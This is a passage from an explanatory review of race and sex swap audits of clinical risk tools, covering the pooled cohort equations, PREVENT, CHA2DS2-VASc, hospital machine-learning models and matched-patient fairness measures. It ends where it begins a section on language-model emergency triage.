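The pooled cohort equations are a real counterpart to the invented calculators above. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published them in 2013 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. For more than a decade, American doctors used them to decide when to discuss statins, which lower cholesterol. Because the formulas are public, researchers can swap race or sex in them without access to a hospital's software.

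### The pooled cohort equations

There are four equations, one each for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. All of them use age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol (higher levels usually go with lower risk), systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. They also have the same form:

risk = 1 − B^exp(L − M).

L is the weighted sum of the person's inputs, M is the average of that sum in the person's group, and B is the probability that someone with average inputs goes ten years without a heart attack or stroke. Each group has its own weights, M and B. For example, smoking affects the estimate more for white women than for Black women (Beaudoin, Curran and Alexander, 2024, *Impact of Race on Classification of Atherosclerotic Risk*). People who are neither Black nor white get the white equation.

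For a 55-year-old nonsmoker without diabetes who has an untreated blood pressure of 120, total cholesterol of 213 and HDL cholesterol of 50, the equations give a risk of 2.1% if the person is a white woman, 3.0% if a Black woman, 5.3% if a white man and 6.1% if a Black man. Changing sex from female to male at least doubles the risk, while changing race moves it by less than one percentage point. All four risks are below the 7.5% decision threshold in the guidelines that relied on these equations, so none of these swaps would count as a violation.

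### The race swap on simulated profiles

Vasan and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Differences in estimates for 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, looked for profiles where race changes the risk estimate. They created simulated profiles by combining ages from 40 to 80 in five-year steps with evenly spaced values of blood pressure and cholesterol and every combination of smoking, diabetes and blood-pressure treatment. This produced 51,840 profiles for each sex. They scored each profile once as Black and once as white, and left out those with a risk below 1% or above 30%, where the guideline advised against using the estimates. That left 30,565 profiles for men and 29,515 for women.

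Among the men, 6,357 profiles were above the 7.5% threshold as Black and below it as white, and 391 were the reverse. These 6,748 violations give a rate of 22.1%. Among the women, the counts were 6,543 and 318, for a rate of 23.2%. In about 95% of the violations, the Black version of the profile was above the threshold.

When the Black version was above the threshold and the white version below it, the median gap in risk was 6.25 percentage points for men and 6.14 for women. The largest gap for men was 22.8 points, for a 45-year-old smoker with diabetes and a treated blood pressure of 180 (28.8% as Black, 6.0% as white). The largest gap for women was 26.8 points, for a 40-year-old non-smoker with diabetes and a treated blood pressure of 160 (29.9% as Black, 3.2% as white).

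Other profiles instead had a much higher predicted risk as white than as Black. A 40-year-old man who smoked and had very high total cholesterol and very low HDL cholesterol had a predicted risk of 23.9% as white and 6.9% as Black. Vasan and van den Heuvel consider differences of this size biologically implausible.

The most extreme cases come from the corners of the grid, where there are few real people. The 45-year-old man, for example, has total cholesterol of 130 and HDL cholesterol of 80, which leaves only 50 for all other kinds of cholesterol. But the 30% limit probably hides even larger gaps, since the Black estimates in the two cases with the largest gaps are just below it. Moderate to large gaps also occurred away from the corners, in some profiles with normal blood pressure and cholesterol, no diabetes and no smoking.

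### From the grid to real patients

Vasan and van den Heuvel then repeated the swap on two groups of real people. One was the third generation of participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running Massachusetts study; this generation is all white. The other was the 2017–18 round of NHANES, a US national health survey. Beaudoin and colleagues used seven NHANES rounds, from 2005 to 2018, and weighted the results to represent the American population. The table gives the rates at the 7.5% threshold.

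| Profiles or people | Number | Above only as Black | Above only as white | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, men | 30,565 | 20.8% | 1.3% | 22.1% |
| Grid, women | 29,515 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 23.2% |
| Framingham, white | 1,272 | 9.5% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| NHANES 2017–18, white | 336 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| NHANES 2017–18, Black | 214 | 14.5% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| NHANES 2005–18, white | 2,946 | 9.6% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
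| NHANES 2005–18, Black | 1,361 | 12.8% | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| NHANES 2005–18, other | 2,495 | 7.7% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

The rates for real people are roughly half of those for the grid, although the equations and the threshold are the same. The difference comes from how often each profile is counted. Let vₖ be 1 if profile k crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not, and let wₖ be the share of people who have that profile. The violation rate is then

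Σ wₖvₖ.

A grid gives every profile the same weight, so a blood pressure of 200 counts as much as one of 120, even though most patients in a clinic have mid-range values. The grid rate is therefore close to the causal discrimination score of Galhotra and colleagues, which covers all permitted inputs, while the rates for real people are apparent discrimination scores.

Diabetes and smoking explain little of the gap between the grid's male profiles and the Framingham men. About 40% of the grid's profiles had diabetes, compared with 49.4% of the male profiles that were above the threshold only as Black. So about 26% of the male profiles with diabetes were above the threshold only as Black, and about 18% of those without. If only one man in ten had diabetes, the overall share would fall from 20.8% to about 18%, still far above the 9.7% of Framingham men. Having fewer smokers would raise the share,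 because smoking was less common among the male profiles above the threshold only as Black (39.7%) than in the whole grid (45%). Most of the gap probably comes from age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

The rates for real people also depend on which patients a study includes. Vasan and van den Heuvel excluded 646 people from the Framingham sample because one of the two risk estimates for each person was below 1% or above 30%. If none of them would have crossed the threshold, including them would lower the rate from 10.8% to 7.2%. Beaudoin and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, who already qualify for statins. That makes sense for a study of treatment decisions, but it removes a group for whom the Black and white equations often give different results.

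In both NHANES studies, the rate was higher for Black than for white participants. The 2017–18 samples are too small to establish a difference, with margins of error of about 4.8 points for Black participants and 3.5 for white participants. One likely reason for the higher rate in the larger study is that its Black participants had a higher average risk, 7.0% compared with 5.8%, so more of them may have been close enough to the threshold for a swap to move them across it.

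In the study by Beaudoin and colleagues, switching equations raised the mean risk of white participants by only 1.0 point and lowered that of Black participants by 1.8 points. But it moved 16.9% of all participants into a different risk category, using three categories with boundaries at 7.5% and 10%.

Vasan and van den Heuvel suggest that calculators could show the Black and white estimates side by side and alert the doctor when they differ by more than 2.5 percentage points or by a factor of more than 1.5. In effect, the tolerance an auditor would set would instead determine when the doctor is warned during the appointment. It would also flag many patients whose treatment does not depend on the difference, such as someone with estimates of 12% and 16%.

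### Swapping sex as well

Poteat, Lett and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Race and Gender Classifications on Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, changed race and sex in the records of Black transgender women living with HIV. Doctors must choose which sex to enter for these patients in practice, because the calculator accepts only "male" or "female" and the right answer is unclear. The share of women who reached the 7.5% threshold was 30.8% when they were scored as Black men, 20.5% as Black women and 14.1% as white women.

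Among Black men, changing only the sex altered the statin advice for 12.9%, and changing only the race altered it for 10.6%. Changing both, so that the patient was entered as a white woman, altered it for 21.2%. The combined change had a larger effect because the equations for women and for white people both tend to give lower risk estimates.

The study is small. It reports 78 participants with valid scores, but its percentages for changed advice match a group of 85. Almost half of the 90 women enrolled were under 40, the lowest age for which the equations are intended. The results illustrate how a sex swap can work, but they can't be used as a rate for the general population.

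### The 2018 revision

*Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* (2018) refitted the equations with newer data and statistical methods, using 26,689 adults from six American cohorts. It found that the original equations overestimated risk by an average of 20% and gave 3.9 million Black adults, 33% of those eligible for the calculation, extreme estimates compared with white adults who had the same risk factors. The upper cutoff for an extreme estimate was 250% of the estimate for white adults.

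This 33% is a tolerance rate, with the tolerance expressed as a ratio rather than in percentage points. It is more than twice the 13.1% threshold rate for Black adults in the table because it also includes people whose treatment would stay the same.

The revision improved accuracy for all four groups and would have moved about 11.8 million adults from above the threshold to below it. According to Vasan and van den Heuvel, newer data and less overfitting (fitting a model to the quirks of its sample) reduced the differences between Black and white estimates but did not remove them. Some of the original violations therefore came from how the equations were fitted rather than from real differences in risk.

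### PREVENT, which has no race input

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT. It does not use race, so its violation rate for race is zero. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* links the removal of race to a scientific consensus that racial differences in cardiovascular risk have social rather than biological causes. PREVENT adds kidney function as an input, and an optional version includes an index of social deprivation based on the patient's zip code.

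Leaving race out of risk equations may reduce accuracy only slightly. MDedge describes a study of 11,638 Americans in which equations without race performed similarly to race-specific ones.

The 2026 American guideline on cholesterol replaces the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT and lowers the treatment thresholds, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The guideline recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. At 10% or above, it recommends a high-intensity statin. The violation rates in the table therefore describe equations that American guidelines no longer recommend for deciding on cholesterol treatment.

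The thresholds had to change because PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that the switch cut the number of people eligible for statins by 70.1% in one primary-care population. Average risk fell most for older, male and Black patients, but statin recommendations fell most, in relative terms, for younger, female and Black patients, probably because the groups differed in how close their old scores were to the 7.5% threshold.

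The overall effect is much smaller with the new thresholds. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the old and new rules to 6,098 adults in a multi-ethnic study. The share of participants with a statin recommendation fell from 55.2% to 50.4%, although 16.4% moved to a lower risk category and 13.1% to a higher one.

PREVENT's accuracy varies by race and ethnicity. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted and actual heart attacks and strokes among 361,778 patients in Northern California. It reported a calibration slope for each group, which is 1 when predictions are accurate, above 1 when the score predicts too little risk and below 1 when it predicts too much. The slope was 1.21 for Black patients, 1.08 for white patients, 1.03 for Hispanic patients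 and 0.86 for Asian patients. If these slopes held exactly, with no other error, a predicted risk of 5% would mean an actual risk of about 6% for a Black patient and 4.3% for an Asian patient. PREVENT still outperformed the pooled cohort equations in every group.

Within the broad Asian category, the slope was 1.01 for Asian Indian patients, 0.77 for Chinese patients and 0.71 for Filipino patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found uneven performance in a Southern Californian health system. After adjustment for age and sex, Filipino adults there had 4.1 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years and Chinese adults had 2.6. PREVENT can reflect such a gap only through differences in its other inputs, such as blood pressure or diabetes.

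*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, by Wang, Hong and colleagues, gives conflicting evidence on whether PREVENT ranks patients by risk better in some racial groups than in others. They used the concordance index, the chance that the person who has an event earlier also has the higher predicted risk. When they compared patients only with others of the same race, the index was almost equal: 0.777 for Black, 0.776 for white and 0.769 for Asian patients. When they also compared patients with people of other races, it was 0.765 for Black, 0.767 for white and 0.840 for Asian patients, which suggests that PREVENT works best for Asian patients. But a version of the measure that ignores the timing of events was lowest for Asian patients, at 0.710, compared with 0.790 for Black and 0.789 for white patients. The study is therefore weak evidence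 that PREVENT works better or worse for Asian patients.

*Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT on people with type 2 diabetes. On a similar measure, where random guessing would score 0.5, PREVENT scored 0.541 for Black, 0.572 for white and 0.600 for Hispanic patients without earlier cardiovascular disease. It did poorly for all three groups, but the test was difficult because it converted ten-year risks into approximate three-year risks.

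PREVENT still has separate equations for women and men, so its violation rate for sex could be above zero. None of these evaluations swapped sex.

### CHA2DS2-VASc and the extra point for women

CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Doctors use it to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and being 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and being 75 or older. Women get one extra point.

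A sex swap therefore changes every patient's score, and an auditor who counted any change in points would report a violation rate of 100%. The treatment advice may be another matter, because the usual cut-off for a high score is two points for men and three for women. Let s be the points for everything except sex, and let A be 1 for women and 0 for men. The score is s + A and the threshold is 2 + A, so the patient reaches the threshold when

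s + A ≥ 2 + A, which is the same as s ≥ 2.

Changing a patient's sex never changes whether they reach the threshold, so the violation rate at the threshold is zero. Women get one extra point, but their threshold is also one point higher. For example, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and no other risk factors has two points as a man and three as a woman, and reaches the threshold in both cases.

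An auditor gets this result only by changing the threshold along with the score. If the auditor keeps the threshold for the recorded sex, men with s = 1 appear to cross it upward when changed to women, and women with s = 2 appear to cross it downward when changed to men. Both crossings are artefacts of the audit. But if a hospital uses a threshold of two points for everyone, the violations are real, and the violation rate is the share of patients with s = 1.

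The extra point comes from studies from around the 1990s and early 2000s, in which women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* says researchers later came to see female sex as a "risk modifier", because women with no other risk factors had no higher risk than men. A fixed point for every woman could not represent that interaction, but the treatment threshold was higher for women, so the point alone did not trigger treatment.

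The difference between women and men has since narrowed. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* summarises a Finnish study of 144,879 patients by Teppo and colleagues. In 2007–08, the score predicted strokes better with the sex point than without it, but this advantage disappeared over the following decade. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* compared the two versions among 126,428 British patients who were not taking anticoagulants. Their C-statistics were similar in every year, between 0.62 and 0.71, but women in the higher-risk category had more strokes than men.

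In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended CHA2DS2-VA, the version of CHA2DS2-VASc without sex, where no locally validated alternative exists. The recommendation rests on expert consensus, the lowest of the society's levels of evidence. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* quotes the society's argument that including gender "complicates clinical practice". *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* adds that CHA2DS2-VASc may not suit people who are non-binary, transgender or taking gender-affirming hormones. The same review also argues for still considering sex, because women have often received too little anticoagulant treatment and tend to fare worse after a stroke.

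Some researchers worry that women will miss treatment under the new score. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* found that, among patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke, 11 of 81 women but only 1 of 80 men had a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of one or less, below the threshold for anticoagulants. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation*, a community study of 3,370 patients with new atrial fibrillation, found that the new score put 3.2% of women below two points.

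These figures do not show that removing the sex point changed anyone's treatment. A woman with one point or less on the new score had at most two on the old one, so she was already below the three-point threshold for women. She loses a recommendation only if her doctor had been using the two-point threshold for both sexes. The 11 women who had strokes are a reason to ask whether the threshold misses too many women, but the old score with its separate thresholds would have missed them too.

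### CHARGE-AF, which has no sex input

CHARGE-AF predicts whether a person will develop atrial fibrillation within five years. Like CHA2DS2-VA, it does not use sex, so its violation rate for sex is zero. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues tested it on three large datasets in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (2022), counting a risk of 5% or more as high. In Explorys, a collection of American health records, women aged 65 to 74 were 33 percentage points less likely than men of the same age to get a high-risk result.

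The score's sensitivity was 0.311 lower for these women than for the men, so it missed about 31 more of every 100 women who went on to develop atrial fibrillation. Its specificity was 0.328 higher, so it also wrongly flagged about 33 fewer of every 100 women who did not develop the condition.

Height and weight probably explain part of the gap. Both are inputs to CHARGE-AF, and both act as proxies for sex because men are taller and heavier on average. Some of the gap may also reflect a real difference in how often women and men of this age develop atrial fibrillation.

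The pooled cohort equations, which are separate for each sex, had gaps of a similar kind in the same dataset. Among people in their fifties, sensitivity was 0.379 lower for women than for men. This group measure therefore does little to distinguish the equations from a score with a sex violation rate of zero.

CHARGE-AF does include race, and being white raises the score. Changing a patient's race from white to Black can therefore only lower the estimate, and any crossing of a risk threshold would be downward. Kartoun and colleagues did not measure individual fairness, so they give no violation rate, but their group results follow the same direction. Among people aged 75 to 84 in Explorys, sensitivity was 0.168 lower for Black than for white patients. The differences by both sex and race were smaller in the UK Biobank, a British research cohort.

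## Machine-learning models tested on hospital records

Testing a machine-learning model built from hospital records by swapping patients' sex or race requires the fitted model and a set of patients not used to train it. Several teams have had both, but few counted how many results changed. Of the studies below, only the one on telehealth reports a violation rate, and its data come from a national survey rather than a hospital. The others reported averages or accuracy after a swap, retrained the model, or compared different patients.

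### Three tests on the same surgical patients

In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) used the records of 52,499 adults who had surgery with a breathing tube at a hospital in St Louis. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on information available before the operation. The models predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Both were more common in men, of whom 4.2% died and 7.8% had a kidney injury, compared with 2.7% and 4.8% of women.

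The models' average predictions also differed between women and men, and Tripathi and colleagues used three tests to find out why. They retrained the models without sex. They swapped every patient's recorded sex in the models that included it. They also compared only women and men whose records were otherwise similar, by matching each woman to a man with a similar propensity score (the probability that a patient is a woman, calculated from the patient's other characteristics).

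Removing or swapping sex left the gap between male and female patients in place or widened it, while matching greatly reduced it. The gap between Black and white patients was smaller to begin with. Removing or swapping race hardly changed it, but matching eliminated or reversed it.

These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose a score adds up its inputs. Let b be the points it adds for being recorded as a woman, and let Δ be women's average points from everything else minus men's. The gap in the original records is Δ + b. After a swap, the men get the b points instead, so the gap becomes Δ − b. Matching balances the other inputs, which brings Δ close to zero and leaves a gap of about b. Removing sex as an input produces a new model, in which proxies for sex may carry some share r of its weight.

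| Test | Gap between women and men | Example with Δ = −1.5, b = 0.2, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | Δ + b | −1.3 |
| Sex swapped | Δ − b | −1.7 |
| Sex removed, model retrained | Δ + rb | −1.4 |
| Matched patients | b | +0.2 |

In this invented example, women score lower because of their other inputs, while the sex field itself raises their scores slightly. Swapping or removing sex therefore widens the gap, and matching reverses it. Swapping shows whether the fitted model uses the sex field. Removing the field shows whether a model without it would still produce much the same difference from the rest of the record. Matching shows whether a difference remains between patients whose records are otherwise alike.

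None of the published results is a violation rate. Tripathi and colleagues computed a prediction for each patient before and after the swap, but they reported group averages, which give only a lower limit on that rate. If a swap reduced the share of women flagged as high-risk from 10% to 8%, at least 2% of women would have a different result. The figure could be as high as 18% if every woman flagged before the swap lost her flag and a different 8% of women gained one.

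The matched comparison left out the 69% of women who had no suitable male match, partly because many had gynaecological or breast surgery. Matching by race left out only 2.8% of Black patients. Even close matches could hide bias in one of the most influential inputs, the anaesthetist's overall judgement of the patient's health. If anaesthetists judged equally ill women and men differently, matching on that judgement would mistake the bias for a real difference in health.

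Matching explained the models' errors less well than it explained their averages. All five models missed a larger share of kidney injuries in women than in men, and gave women fewer false alarms. Swapping sex did not change these gaps, while matching changed them greatly but in no consistent direction, sometimes reversing them. Training separate models for each group helped somewhat.

### Accuracy after a swap

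*Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* covered 173,856 visits to one American hospital's emergency department between 2019 and 2021, all by patients at the middle of five urgency levels. The outcome was a wait of at least 30 minutes after triage, which happened in 48% of visits. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted tree model on 70% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The model's AUROC (the C-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.81.

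The researchers then changed women to men, Black patients to white, Hispanic patients to white and uninsured patients to insured, one change at a time. Accuracy stayed at 75% after each change. The paper's text describes an improvement in the false negative rate (the share of long waits that the model missed), but its table gives 21% before and after.

The model was right for 75% of women as recorded. If it was also right for 75% of them with their sex changed, the violation rate for women could be anywhere from zero (no predictions changed) to 50% (25% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong). The true rate is probably much lower than 50%, because the model relied mainly on how patients arrived and how crowded the department was. But the study produced both predictions for every patient, so the changes could have been counted directly.

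Accuracy is also a problematic measure here because the study compared the prediction for the altered record with the real patient's wait. Nobody knows how long a woman would have waited if the staff had seen a man with the same symptoms. A violation rate avoids this problem because it compares the predictions for the original and altered records and requires no outcome.

On unaltered records, the model missed 24% of long waits among men and 18% among women. It missed 24% among both Black and white patients and 15% among Hispanic patients.

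### A violation rate from survey data

In *Predicting Anticipated Telehealth Use*, Wang and Sambamoorthi (2026) used a gradient-boosted tree model to predict whether 2,081 American adults who had had a remote medical appointment in the past year would be willing to have another. About 8% would not. The model's AUROC was 0.90. Changing only the recorded sex altered the prediction for 2.4% of people, and changing only race or ethnicity altered it for 1.3%.

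Wang and Sambamoorthi suggest that a rate below 3% to 5% is a reasonable target, but they do not derive it from the consequences of a changed prediction. Whether 2.4% is small depends partly on how many people the model flags. Its published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about a fifth of respondents as unwilling, so the number of people whose prediction changed with sex was about one-ninth of the number flagged. For a model that flagged only 3% of people, the same violation rate would be very high.

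The 2.4% is also subject to sampling error. Its margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points if it covers all 2,081 respondents. If it covers only a held-out fifth of them, the margin is about 1.5 points, and the true rate could be above 3%.

Despite its low violation rates, the model performed worse for women than for men. It identified 94% of the unwilling men but 80% of the unwilling women. Of the people it flagged as unwilling, 56% of the men and 16% of the women actually were. The most influential inputs were four answers about people's experience of telehealth, such as whether it was convenient and whether they had technical problems. Wang and Sambamoorthi also built a simple points score from these four answers alone, which had an AUROC of 0.88 and a violation rate of zero for both sex and race.

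*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) used records from 3,880 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, to predict who would need surgery within six months of being diagnosed with glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Its logistic regression model identified 78% of the white women who had surgery but 45% of the white men. Souligne and Subbian then shuffled the race and gender labels between patients 200 times to see how large the gaps in error rates would be if group membership were random. In this test, the observed gaps were no larger than would be expected by chance.

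Souligne and Subbian warn against taking a result near zero as proof of fairness. Their measure also approaches zero when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does. The test compares the error rates of groups, so it doesn't show how many patients would get a different result if their race or gender were changed.

### Adding race to intensive-care models

Karim, Pias and colleagues, in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, varied the demographic information used to train the models instead of changing a patient's sex or race. They used two American intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-III with 21,139 patient records and eICU with 30,680. The models used the first 48 hours of measurements, such as blood pressure and temperature, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The three types of model were an LSTM and a Transformer, which are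 neural networks that can process a series of measurements, and BERT, a language model that received the measurements as text. The researchers trained each type without demographic information, with gender, with race and with both.

When race was added as an input, the share of deaths among Asian patients that the LSTM predicted on MIMIC-III fell from 79% to 46%, a relative drop of 41.9%. The Transformer's share for Hispanic patients fell from 90% to 60%.

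Both results come from very few deaths. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 Asian patients, of whom 13 died. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which makes 39 predictions for those 13 patients. The LSTM would have correctly predicted death in 31 of the 39 without race and 18 with it. The 41.9% fall is also the largest of many comparisons across three models, two datasets and four racial groups. In some of the others, adding race improved performance. For Asian patients in MIMIC-III, it raised the Transformer's balanced accuracy from 0.78 to 0.85. Karim and colleagues report that the differences in performance were not statistically significant.

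They also counted changed predictions, which looks more like a violation rate. When BERT received race, its prediction changed for at least 13% of the Asian patients in MIMIC-III, mostly from a correct prediction of survival to a wrong prediction of death. But the two predictions come from separately trained models, each with its own decision threshold. For the LSTM on MIMIC-III, the threshold ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 depending on the demographic inputs. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 could therefore get a different result even if both models estimated the same risk.

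The studies of predictive multiplicity found that retraining can change predictions even when the inputs stay the same. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the changes. To check, one could train two copies of the model without race, changing only the random starting values, and count how many predictions differ between them. Only changes beyond that number would be evidence of an effect of race.

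An attribute swap avoids this source of noise because it uses one fitted model, but the auditor should still run both versions of the record on the same computer setup. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined how numerical settings affect fairness audits, using data that included hospital readmissions. It warns that in clinical use, a change of settings alone can alter decisions for the patients closest to the threshold. A swap is also most likely to change results for these patients.

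### Comparing patients with their nearest neighbours

Every attribute swap creates a patient who does not exist. A woman's record with the sex changed to male still has her height, blood test results and history of treatment as a woman. A causal simulation of hospital patients by Pfohl and colleagues tries to change such details as well. Another option is to use only real patients, which also lets the auditor work from the records and stored predictions without running the model again.

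Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced an early measure of this kind, the consistency index. For each patient, the auditor finds the k patients with the most similar records and compares the patient's result with the average of theirs. If Rᵢ is the recommendation for patient i (1 or 0) and Nᵢ is the average recommendation among the k neighbours, the index in its usual form is

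consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |Rᵢ − Nᵢ|.

If a patient and three of their five nearest neighbours get a recommendation for treatment, Nᵢ is 0.6 and the patient adds 0.4 to the sum. An index of 1 means every patient gets the same result as all of their neighbours. The software package fairdo uses five neighbours by default.

The consistency index compares each patient's result with those of the nearest neighbours, whichever group they belong to. If a model recommended treatment for every man and no woman, changing the recorded sex would change the result for every patient. The index could still be close to 1 if the records included height and type of surgery, because most patients' nearest neighbours would then be of the same sex. A high consistency index therefore does not show that the violation rate for sex or race is low.

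### Matched pairs

A matched-counterpart test solves this problem by choosing the neighbour from the other group. *Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied one to patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care data. Removing extreme values left 990 Black and 9,254 white patients. A random forest predicted whether each patient would receive no ventilation, extra oxygen or invasive ventilation.

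The researchers first used a propensity model to estimate each patient's race from the other characteristics, and treated patients with similar estimates, or propensity scores, as possible matches. Patients with the same score can still differ in many ways, so the researchers then compared their age, vital signs and severity of illness directly and chose the closest pairs.

The average prediction differed between the racial groups by 3.5 percentage points among all patients and by 5.8 points among the matched pairs. The matched-pair difference had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across five rounds of testing. A paired t-test, which checks whether the differences within pairs average zero, gave a p-value below 0.001. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing whole groups can understate bias between similar patients.

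The test has a direct link to the inequality of Dwork and colleagues. If a model satisfies it with the distance multiplied by a constant L, and every matched pair is within a distance δ, then

|average of (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)| ≤ average of |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| ≤ L × δ,

where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the predictions for the two patients in a pair. A gap larger than L × δ would prove that the model breaks the inequality. In practice, the auditor has to choose L, and a gap of 5.8 points proves nothing until that choice is made.

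A gap between matched patients also does not prove that the model uses race. The sepsis study's published list of inputs includes gender but not race. If race was not an input, the random forest's violation rate for race was zero, and the 5.8-point gap must come from small remaining differences in the other inputs. Small input differences can produce large differences in a random forest's predictions because those predictions change in steps.

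Wang and colleagues checked the matches by comparing 16 characteristics between Black and white patients. Ten differed significantly before matching, five after the propensity step alone, and none after both steps. This suggests the matching worked, but a smaller sample also makes differences harder to detect. For example, the gap in average blood glucose roughly doubled after matching, from 0.6% to 1.2%, and was still not significant.

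Stricter matching leaves fewer pairs, while looser matching brings back differences between the groups, and sometimes no compromise is acceptable. Wang and colleagues left two non-medical datasets out of the test because the propensity model could identify race or sex perfectly from the other columns, which meant the groups had no overlap. An attribute swap would still have produced a number for these datasets, but the altered records might have described people unlike anyone in the data.

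### EquiLense

*Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes EquiLense, an auditing tool that also compares real patients but allows each one several matches. The study covered 59,047 surgical patients aged 50 or over. Its main outcome was delirium (sudden confusion) after surgery, which 14.9% of them had. A gradient-boosted tree model trained on 80% of the patients reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the rest, but identified only 26% of the delirium cases.

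The tool's new measure is the Mean Predicted Probability Difference, or MPPD. To calculate the basic version, the auditor matches each white patient with all patients whose clinical records are within a set distance, then takes the absolute difference in predicted risk for each pair. A group's MPPD is the average of these differences over its matched pairs. A second version compares every pair of groups, so no group has to serve as the standard.

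For white patients, the MPPD was 0.074 when their matches were also white and 0.119 when their matches were Asian. This difference of 0.045 was the largest for any racial or ethnic group.

The figure of 0.074 shows why an MPPD needs a baseline. Two white patients with similar records still differ a little, and their predicted risks differ too. These differences don't cancel out because the measure uses absolute values. An attribute swap needs no such baseline for an ordinary fitted model, since only the swapped field changes.

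The MPPD also uses absolute differences, so it does not show whether Asian patients had higher or lower predicted risks, and their average risk may not have differed at all. If predicted risks within matched pairs are independent and normally distributed, an MPPD of 0.074 among white patients corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. The figure of 0.119 could then reflect a systematic difference, with the matched Asian patients having the same spread but an average risk about 11 points higher or lower. It could also arise if the averages were the same but the model's predictions for Asian patients were more variable, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. Reporting the average signed difference alongside the MPPD would help distinguish these explanations.

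The result also depends on how similarity is defined. Xu and colleagues found smaller differences between similar patients when they used the full set of clinical information than when they used only age, body mass index and other illnesses. Their default measure, cosine distance, compares the proportions between a patient's values and ignores their overall size. After standardisation, a patient one standard deviation above average in age, weight and other illnesses has a cosine distance of zero from a patient three standard deviations above average in all three. The tool would treat them as a perfect match on those variables, though the second is much older and sicker. Users can choose another distance or a stricter limit.

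Some patients have no match and drop out of the average, while those with many matches can count many times. Small groups are a particular problem. The test set contained only 32 Native American patients, so Xu and colleagues advise caution in comparing them with Black patients.

They also retrained the model without race and ethnicity. The AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, and the MPPD fell for most pairs of groups. The violation rate for race would have fallen to zero. Any remaining differences between matched patients came from the rest of their records, and the MPPD can't show whether they reflected proxies for race, poor matches or medically relevant differences.

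## Language models that assign triage levels

A language model may give different answers to the same record, unlike the fitted models in the earlier studies. An auditor who swaps sex or race in a written case therefore has to estimate how many of the changed answers would have changed without the swap. Several teams have run such audits on emergency triage, the decision about how soon each arriving patient needs care.

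### Swapping a written case

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) puts the share at roughly 80% to 94% of hospitals. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, define its five levels as follows:

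- Level 1: the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention.
- Level 2: the patient is at high risk, has an altered mental state, or is in severe pain or distress.
- Level 3: the patient is stable but will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan.
- Level 4: the patient is stable and will probably need one resource.
- Level 5: the patient is stable and will probably need none.

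In one case from EQUITRIAGE, the audit by Young and Matthews, the patient is Keisha, a 59-year-old female with abdominal pain and rapid breathing. The text also gives her vital signs, pain score and medications. In the swapped version the patient is DeShawn, a 59-year-old male, and everything else stays the same. The hospital records contained no names, so Young and Matthews added one to every case. Because many names suggest a race as well as a gender, they took each new name from a list for the same race. Other audits state the patient's race and change that too.

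### Rate and direction in EQUITRIAGE

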